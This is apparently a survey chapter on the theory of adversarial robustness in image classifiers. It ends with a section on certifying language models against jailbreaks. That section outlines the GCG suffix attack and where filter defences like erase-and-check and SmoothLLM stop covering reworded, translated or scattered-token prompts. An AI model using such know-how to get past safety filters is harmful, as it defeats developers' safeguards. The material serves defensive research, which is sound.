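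### How a few errors end up near almost every input

Suppose inputs come evenly from the whole 1,000-dimensional sphere, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, use a two-step argument that puts nearly every input close to an error:

1. Collect all points within 0.1 of an error, and suppose they cover at most half the sphere. The remaining points then cover at least half, so all but 0.42% of the sphere lies within 0.1 of a remaining point. The errors cover 1%, so some error must lie within 0.1 of a remaining point. This is a contradiction, because the remaining points are all further than 0.1 from every error. The collected points therefore cover more than half the sphere.
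2. All but 0.42% of the sphere then lies within 0.1 of a collected point, and so within 0.2 of an error.

The actual distances are even shorter. Errors are furthest from other points when they form a cap around one pole, but in 1,000 dimensions a cap covering 1% of the surface comes within 0.074 of the equator. The average distance to an error is therefore at most about 0.074, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the average distance.

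Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on an artificial task. The classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, an input lies on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Across 60 networks of three designs, the average distance was always close to the largest that the theorem allows for the network's error rate.

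The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its hidden values, which suits this task. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it made no errors in 20 million random tests, but its boundary was wrong along 325 of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples. When they started from a perfect network and continued training, adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps, because training lowered the average loss while raising the worst-case loss.

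The two-step argument works wherever concentration of measure holds. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many such cases, including data with independent coordinates, when distance is the number of coordinates changed. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent and a classifier erred on 1% of images, changing about 170 values would be enough to cause an error on 99% of images. Photographs don't fit this case because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

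Training sets do meet this condition, because researchers usually assume that the examples are drawn independently. If a deterministic training method would get a particular image wrong for 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples, then for 99% of training sets, an attacker who sees the whole set can cause the same error by replacing about 680 examples with other correctly labelled ones. This is consistent with the voting defence for poisoned data, because that defence's CIFAR-10 guarantee covers only nine insertions or removals.

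### Theorems that apply even to perfect classifiers

Two of the 2018 theorems hold even for a classifier that makes no errors. They count any nearby input that the classifier labels differently as an adversarial example, even if the new label is correct. When these theorems apply, the classes lie so close together that some tiny change to almost any input would change even a perfect classifier's label.

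Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve into an image, with similar lists giving similar images. Suppose the generator's Lipschitz constant is 1 and its images are on average as long as the lists, about √d. Then, for any classifier that puts no more than half of the images in any one class, a change of length 2 is enough to alter the label of at least 83% of the images. This change is 20% of the average image's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000.

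Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 using an image generator with d = 100. For a quarter of images, some change of at most 10% of the image's length must alter the label. An attack-trained network was far less robust than this limit allows, since changes of 0.2% were enough to alter the label for a quarter of images. The theorem therefore leaves room for much more robust classifiers on this task.

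Shafahi and colleagues instead limit how densely a class may fill any part of the space. For data on the sphere, suppose the classifier assigns at most half the surface to a class, and the class's density is nowhere more than V times the uniform density. Then the chance that a random member of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is at least 1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2). With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 99.6% for V = 1 and 96% for V = 10. The bound falls to zero at V = 236, so it gives no guarantee for a class spread evenly over less than 0.42% of the sphere.

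A similar theorem holds for the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1. If a class fills the cube evenly, at least 99.97% of its images are misclassified or have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of 1. But this guarantee also weakens quickly for denser classes. If a class of CIFAR-10 images uses only half the brightness range of each value, its density is 2³⁰⁷² times that of evenly spread data, and the theorem guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal.

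The cube theorem is weak for ℓ∞ attacks even if the data are evenly spread. If a classifier checks only whether one pixel value is above 0.5, an attack of size 8/255 can change its answer on just 6% of such images. Shafahi and colleagues note that examples like this show their ℓ∞ bound is nearly the best possible.

### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

Photographs are far from evenly spread, because most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Adding pixels does not necessarily make a class more evenly spread. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the dimension, but it also doubles both the image's ℓ2 length and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier, so the ratio between them stays the same. They also compared enlarged digits (3,136 coordinates) with CIFAR-10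 images (3,072). The CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs and suspect that the limits on robustness for complex images are severe.

Later measurements do not support that suspicion for CIFAR-10. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a way to estimate, from sample images, how strongly concentration of measure limits robustness. The method looks for the best region for a classifier's errors, one that contains a given share of images but has few others nearby. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) improved the search. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it found a region where only 6.3% of images are either inside or close enough for an attack to move them inside. A classifier that erred only there would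 keep more than 93.7% accuracy under attack, so concentration explains little of the gap between 75% and 100%.

Gilmer and colleagues had found something similar for handwritten digits. A region containing 1% of the digits could be an average distance of 6.59 from the digits, but an ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits had errors only 1.3 away on average.

These estimates may be too optimistic, because they allow errors where no real classifier would make them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that real errors tend to fall on images whose labels are uncertain, and argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels. No one knows whether training could produce a classifier with its errors in the ideal region, either.

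A more direct test is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calculated the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance found, as a fraction of the full brightness range.

| Data | Attack budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
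|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Selected ImageNet classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training figure for house numbers excludes three of the 73,257 images, which were either very noisy or duplicates with conflicting labels. The ImageNet data also contained a few such images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the attack budget, so no two balls around differently labelled images touch.

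If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that returns the class of the closest possible image is robust to any change shorter than r. The changed image is still less than r from the original and more than r from every image of another class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27/255.

The rule requires knowing every possible image of each class, not just the training images. A larger sample would contain closer pairs of images from different classes, such as a dog that looks much like a cat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness on new images, but argue that such pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

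### Small, separated classes

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a tiny part of the space. An image is safe only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region that gets its label, and in high dimensions almost none of a region's volume is that deep. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, reducing the radius of a ball by 1% leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume.

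Two classes could occupy the same small volume, so Pal and colleagues also require the small regions to be well separated, and prove that a robust classifier then exists. If each class has at most a share δ of its images outside its own region, and at most a share γ of them within 2ε of another class's region, some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under any attack of size up to ε.

One of their examples uses the same kind of sphere on which every classifier with errors was vulnerable when the data were evenly spread. Class 1 surrounds a point P, and its distances from P are evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit near P, so the guarantee of Shafahi and colleagues no longer applies. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P. A boundary 0.8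 from P therefore protects nearly every point of both classes against changes of up to 0.6. That is three times the distance within which nearly every evenly spread input could be changed into an error.

"Concentration" has nearly opposite meanings in these results. Concentration of measure is strong for evenly spread data and makes robustness harder, while concentration of a class in a small volume makes it easier. Pal and colleagues' theorem shows that a robust classifier exists but gives no general way to find it. They also built a certified classifier for data near a few flat, low-dimensional subspaces and tested it on handwritten digits. For some changes to the input, it gave a certificate when randomized smoothing did not. They warn that real data may not lie near such subspaces.

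### What human vision proves

People classify photographs well and do not notice small changes to them. Prach and Lampert treat this as proof that accurate, robust classifiers exist. This conclusion is almost true by definition, because people also supply the correct labels. If nobody can tell an altered photograph from the original, both have the same correct label, and a function that always gives the human answer is robust to that change.

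Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions, because any classifier of images from such a generator, including a person, would be easy to fool.

Nobody knows how large a change to an image human vision can withstand, because nobody can compute gradients through a brain to search for the worst change. Human vision also does not prove that a computer can learn the same skill from labelled examples. Prach and Lampert constructed a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple algorithm always learns a perfectly accurate one. They used it to show that meeting both conditions does not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

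### When the label ought to change

A classifier can also be too robust, keeping the same label even when a change turns a 3 into a 5. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes within the radius a defence protects. For each handwritten digit, their program found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the ℓ∞ budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

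With a budget of 0.3, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 21% of the automatic changes and 26% of the handmade ones. With a budget of 0.4, these figures rose to 37% and 88%.

One defence had a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the automatic changes of that size, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers only 63% of the time. On the handmade changes, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proofs were correct, but the classifier's labels were often wrong because the changes had altered the digits. Adversarial training had a similar effect. On changes of size 0.3 that had altered the human label, an undefended network agreed with the human labellers 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size agreed with them 0% of the time.

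These results also weaken the evidence from distances between images. The closest handwritten digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, which suggests that a radius of 0.3 is safe. Yet people changed their answer on more than a fifth of the digits altered by that much. The distance between labelled digits can mislead because the data contain only a small sample of the images that people would accept as a 3 or a 5.

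The same problem arises with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, even though the distances between its classes suggest that changes of up to 27/255 are safe. On ImageNet, adding a pattern of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Some researchers have trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of 32/255, which is probably too much to demand, but the usual 8/255 seems reasonable.

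No single radius suits every change, because these distances don't measure whether a change alters what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same length was invisible. A classifier with a certificate of radius 19 for this photograph would still call the pineapple a goldfinch, while one with a much smaller radius might be fooled by changes nobody can see. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that designing a distance that always matches human judgement is as hard as the classification task.

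### Which claims survive for natural images?

None of the 2018 theorems shows that most photographs must have adversarial examples at the usual perturbation budgets. The theorems that cover perfect classifiers require data far more spread out than photographs seem to be, and those that assume the classifier makes some errors still allow over 90% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. There is good evidence that a robust classifier exists for natural images, but nobody has proved it, because nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still raises the question of whether natural images meet the assumptions of either side.

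Some recent theorems are about the network rather than the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. This may help explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but it doesn't rule out a defence, because a defender can choose a different architecture and train it.

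The strongest surviving claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable concerns changes large enough to alter an input's true label. If such a change fits within the radius, a classifier that keeps its answer is wrong on the original or the changed input, and one that changes its answer cannot be certified. This already happens for some CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 25/255, so no advance in training or verification can give those images a correct certificate at that radius.

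## What does robustness cost in accuracy, data, size and computation?

A robust classifier for photographs probably exists, but a defender still has to build it. Building it can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and require more training data, a larger network and more computation. Researchers have proved lower bounds on the accuracy lost and on the data, network size and computation needed, but each proof covers only certain data or learning methods. Trained networks often do better than the theorems might suggest.

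### Accuracy: one reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task where accuracy and robustness conflict however much data the defender has. The label is +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other features is only weakly related to the label, because it is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label.

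Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a shift of 0.03. A single feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is then right 0.1% of the time. The same attack can't flip the first feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

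No classifier can combine the two advantages. Suppose one is right on 99% of untouched inputs:

1. In 5% of untouched inputs, the first feature is wrong and the weak features are right. The classifier's errors add up to at most 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these cases.
2. The attacker takes an input whose first feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like an untouched input from the other class whose first feature happens to be wrong.
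3. The classifier therefore follows the first feature on at most a fifth of these attacked inputs. That makes it right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. (Including the other 5% of inputs does not raise this limit.)

By the same argument, a classifier with 96% accuracy on clean inputs can have at most 76% accuracy under attack. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, with slightly stronger weak features, a standard linear method has above 99% accuracy on clean inputs and below 1% under attack. Training the same classifier on worst-case inputs gives 95% accuracy in both cases.

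The theorem assumes that the data has weak features that an attacker can reverse and no reliable feature that is good enough on its own. It does not show that photographs meet these conditions. In experiments on handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it only when there were many.

### Does label uncertainty limit certified accuracy?

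Requiring robustness also lowers the best possible accuracy wherever two classes touch. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes at 0.5. A perfect classifier exists, but no classifier can be robustly right on more than 90% of inputs at a radius of 0.05, because an attacker can push inputs within 0.05 of the boundary across it.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) try to calculate this kind of limit for real data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have on a task, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. They spread every input over its perturbation ball, which makes the classes overlap more, and then count the inputs in or near the overlap. On an artificial task with two interlocking crescents, they calculated a limit of 85.72%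 certified accuracy, and certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the calculated limit was 67.49%, which would leave almost no room for progress because the best ReLU network in the 2026 verification benchmark certified 66.04%.

There are good reasons to doubt the CIFAR-10 limit. Zhang and Sun had to estimate the distribution of photographs, so they placed a blur around each sample image and added up the blurs. In 3,072 dimensions, blurs from different classes can overlap even if the photographs do not, and the closest training images with different labels are 54/255 apart. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) also reports a network with 76.14% accuracy under the standard four attacks at 2/255. The network's true robust accuracy may be lower, but the limit can hold only if the attacks missed adversarial examples for nearly 9% of all test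 images.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. Suppose each class is a single point, the two points are 2.5 apart, and the radius is 1. A boundary halfway between them protects both, so 100% robust accuracy is possible. The formula gives 75%, because it first spreads each point over a ball of radius 1 and then requires another margin of 1 around the spread-out points. The idea behind the formula is sound, since no classifier can be robustly right about an image whose label is truly uncertain, but 67.49% is an estimate and not a proven upper limit.

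### Data: why one example can be enough for accuracy but not for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can take far more examples than ordinary learning. In their task, each of the two classes is normally distributed around its own centre, and one centre is the negative of the other.

Suppose inputs have 10,000 coordinates. The centre of one class is +1 or −1 in each coordinate, in a pattern the learner doesn't know, and the noise in every coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. The learner sees one labelled example and uses its coordinates as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, because slight agreements across thousands of coordinates add up to an average score of about 10,000.

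However, most of each weight is noise. The weights average about 4 in size, while the true pattern has a size of 1. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.5 can exploit the noise as well as the pattern, which lowers the score by about 20,000 and reduces accuracy to almost zero. If the learner averages ten examples instead, much of the noise cancels, and the classifier is right about 99.5% of the time under the same attack.

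Schmidt and colleagues let the noise grow with the fourth root of the dimension d, and one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy at this noise level. For an attack of size ε, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly like ε²√d. With too few examples, no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack.

The result depends on the data. If every coordinate is +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white picture, the learner can round each value before classifying. Rounding removes any small change, so one example is enough again. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why handwritten digits are easier to defend than photographs. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

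The extra examples do not always need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under attack. Measuring the second part requires no labels, so a defender can reduce it with unlabelled images.

Many recent defences train on artificial images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images and images generated by a diffusion model, with an attack budget of 8/255.

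| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so much of the apparent conflict between them on CIFAR-10 seems to come from a shortage of data. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the conflict remains even with unlimited data. The image generator was trained on CIFAR-10, so some of the gain must come from making better use of the same photographs.

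### Why the best learner may need to combine classifiers

The VC dimension, learning theory's standard measure of how many examples a task can require, is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can shatter. A family shatters a set if, for every way of labelling the points in it, some classifier in the family produces those labels. For example, classifiers that label numbers by whether they exceed a threshold can shatter one point but not two, because none labels the smaller number positive and the larger one negative. If the VC dimension is finite, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the accuracy of the best classifier in the family, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on how the data are distributed.

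In ordinary learning, it is enough to pick the member of the family that makes the fewest training errors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, but that the learner may have to be improper, meaning that it can return something outside the family.

Their counterexample starts with many points whose perturbation balls do not overlap. Every classifier in the family labels everything positive except for a few isolated "holes", each inside one of the balls. Different classifiers have holes in different combinations of balls, and no two share a hole. All the training examples are positive, and some classifier has no holes in any ball the data can come from. A proper learner can avoid classifiers with holes near the examples it has seen, but it can't tell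 which of the other balls the data can come from. The family's VC dimension is only 1, yet Montasser and colleagues extend the family so that no number of examples is enough for any proper learner.

An improper learner can take a majority vote of three classifiers from the basic family. At most one of them is negative at any given point, so the vote is positive everywhere. The general method also takes a vote, using classifiers trained on small subsets of the examples. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and the theorem gives no bound on computing time.

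Adversarial training normally returns a single network of a chosen design, so it is a proper method. The counterexample is a reason to consider combining networks when training a single one stops improving, although nobody has shown that practical image networks resemble it.

### Size: the law of robustness

A model with as many adjustable parameters as training examples can usually fit every label. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. If a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(nd/p).

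The proof relies on isoperimetry, the assumption that any smooth function of a random input is nearly constant, as on the high-dimensional sphere in the previous section. For random labels of +1 and −1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it works as follows:

1. Choose a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. Under isoperimetry, its values rarely differ from their average by much more than L/√d.
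2. At least one of the two labels is 1 or more away from that average. The chance that the function takes this value at a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²).
3. About half the training examples have that label. The chance that the function fits all of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
4. A family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits the data is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

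The law is close to the best possible. A model can store all n training examples, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height at each one.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. The pixels are far from independent, so Bubeck and Sellke use an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. With an effective dimension of 100, a network with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Reducing it to 1 would take 6 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law gives a rough estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters, which is closer to these results than one parameter per image.

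For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, many more than robust image networks have. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons "highly speculative". The law concerns ℓ2 distance and the fit to training data, while the experiments measured ℓ∞ robustness on new images.

The law also holds only under conditions that a defender may avoid. The labels must be noisy, and the model must fit them more closely than a perfect predictor would. A network that stops training early doesn't fit them that closely, and one that sees each of several hundred million generated images only once probably doesn't either. The parameters must also be limited in magnitude and affect the output smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks that break the law by using enormous weights.

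Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that two-layer networks could not also benefit from enormous weights, and that a network with m neurons must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m). Shmalo (2026) proved this for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. Each ReLU neuron creates a crease in the function, and creases in different places can't cancel. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can jump by at most 2L at a crease, which limits how much each neuron can contribute, however large its original weights. The version without the logarithm remains open, as does much of the conjecture for smooth activations.

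Other work weakens the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes isoperimetry, but its bound for bounded data, about √(n/p), does not grow with the dimension. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) keeps the growth with dimension for data with heavier tails than a bell curve. A 2026 proof of the KLS conjecture, a long-standing problem about high-dimensional geometry, removes a logarithmic factor from one of Peter's results. With that factor removed, the full law holds only while the number of parameters is not too large compared with the number of examples. Beyond that point the bound weakens, and the number of parameters that a smooth fit is proved to need drops from about nd to about n√d.

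### Computation: when a robust classifier exists but is hard to find

Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding a robust classifier may take too long. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that, for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists and computing time is unlimited. They then constructed a task where computing time is the obstacle. The two classes have the same bell-curve distribution in every direction but one, where they occupy separate bands. An extra coordinate reveals the class, but an attacker can change that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to find the hidden direction. No efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it, and many forms of gradient training learn this way.

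Degwekar and colleagues extend the barrier to every efficient algorithm, under standard cryptographic assumptions, with a task that hides the class in the output of a pseudorandom generator. An error-correcting code adds redundancy so that a decoder can undo a limited number of changes, which lets a classifier with the secret key withstand changes to the other bits as well. Proofs about filtering prompts for language models use similar ideas.

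Gradient training can also fail to find a robust network that exists on tasks that involve no cryptography. In 2022, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly at right angles. They proved that the networks that separate the examples with the smallest weights are fragile, and continued training tends towards these networks.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 100 inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The smallest weights that classify every input correctly by the same score margin put the decision boundary at a distance of 1/√100, or 0.1, from each of them. But the inputs are 1.41 apart, so a classifier that returns the label of the nearest training input withstands changes of up to 0.7. Vardi and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can also withstand changes of a fixed fraction of the input's length, but that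 gradient training finds a network that becomes more fragile as the number of examples grows. Their theorem covers ordinary training, so it is an argument for adversarial training.

### Detecting attacks is not much easier

A defender might try to reject altered inputs instead of classifying them correctly. Tramèr proved in 2022 that this is nearly as hard, if computing time is ignored. Suppose a system accepts and correctly classifies an untouched input, and for any change of up to ε it either gives the same label or rejects the input. It can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

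1. Given a possibly altered input, search every point within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
2. If the attacker changed the input by at most ε/2, the untouched original is among these points, so the search succeeds.
3. Any accepted point is within ε/2 of the altered input, and so within ε of the original. The system must therefore give it the correct label.

The search can take exponential time, so this is not a practical defence, but the result is useful for judging claims about detectors. If a detector works at 8/255, then a robust but very slow classifier exists at 4/255. Tramèr examined 13 published detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers. Either these detectors were a major breakthrough, or stronger attacks would break them. The theorem leaves open whether detection can be much faster than robust classification.

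### How far can adversarial training scale?

Running the attacks makes adversarial training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. One-step attacks need less computation, but training with them can fail badly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, two one-step methods produced networks with 0% accuracy under strong attacks with a perturbation size of 12/255, although a modified method kept 32%.

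Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results, adjusted for the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains.

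The formula showed that earlier defenders had used networks too large for their training data. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The largest run reached 73.71% accuracy under the standard four attacks at 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy.

Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top graphics processors of 2024. This forecast extends far beyond the experiments, whose largest run used over 10²¹ operations, and it assumes that architectures and training methods don't improve.

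To find out what limits accuracy, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Using their labels and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 images invalid because the attack had made the object unclear or turned it into something else. Excluding these from the test set, the network's accuracy was 79.49%. The result suggests that even the usual budget of 8/255 can change the correct label of some CIFAR-10 images when the attack targets a robust network, though three researchers are a very small sample.

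RobustBench, the public leaderboard, ranks this network first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison is for a modified version with an extra processing step. A stronger attack, which works around the missing gradient of that step, has since reduced the modified version's accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the original network. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer reached 74.97% under the standard four attacks, the highest figure reported so far that no later attack is known to have lowered. Its clean accuracy was 95.76%.

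## What can be certified about a language model?

The certificates described so far cover a limited change to an input whose correct label is known. Attacks on language models rarely fit that description. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who wants the model to carry out a request its developers trained it to refuse. The user has no reason to keep the change small or hidden, and can rewrite the whole prompt if one wording fails.

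A language model also takes a different kind of input, a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't change by 2/255 as a pixel value can, and adding a token makes the input longer. An attacker who can choose 20 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings.

A verifier for an image classifier proves that one score stays above another. A chatbot's answer may run to several pages, and there is no agreed formula for deciding whether it is harmful. Certificates against jailbreaks therefore rely on a program to judge whether a prompt or an answer is harmful, and that program's mistakes carry over to the certificates.

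The standard automated jailbreak is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. It repeatedly swaps single tokens, guided by the model's gradient, and keeps the swaps that work best. The suffix usually looks like gibberish. As with images, defences without certificates have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, put a filter in front of the language model. Their procedure, erase-and-check, works as follows for suffixes of up to d tokens:

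1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these d + 1 texts harmful.

Suppose the filter classifies "Write a phishing email to a bank's customers" as harmful, and an attacker appends 15 tokens of gibberish. Once the procedure has erased those 15 tokens, the filter receives the original request, so the procedure rejects the prompt. This works for any suffix of up to d tokens. When d = 20, the procedure covers all 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens with 21 runs of the filter.

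The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without a suffix. Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 such prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected 100% of 120. Used without erasing, the DistilBERT filter missed every harmful prompt after GCG had added 20 tokens.

The guarantee covers only harmful prompts, so a filter that rejected everything would score perfectly. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measured how often safe prompts were rejected. Each erasure gives the filter another chance to reject a safe prompt by mistake. For example, "How do I kill a process in Linux?" can become "How do I kill". Training DistilBERT on such fragments reduced these errors, and the procedure accepted 98% of safe prompts, compared with 97% with Llama 2 as the filter.

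The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. The table gives the number for a received prompt of 100 tokens, of which the attacker may have added up to 20.

| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

In tests with DistilBERT, covering one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt, while covering six scattered tokens took 28 seconds. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens.

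Erase-and-check certifies only the filter, not what the language model writes in response to a prompt that passes. The guarantee also requires the harmful request to remain intact inside the longer prompt. If an attacker rewords or translates the request, the guarantee applies only if the filter recognises the new version too. Separate impossibility proofs address whether any filter can recognise every harmful prompt.

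### SmoothLLM

The defence in *SmoothLLM* (2023) makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns an answer whose label matches the majority.

The smoothing theorem for images holds for any base classifier, but SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. The guarantee then follows from calculating how many changes fall in the suffix.

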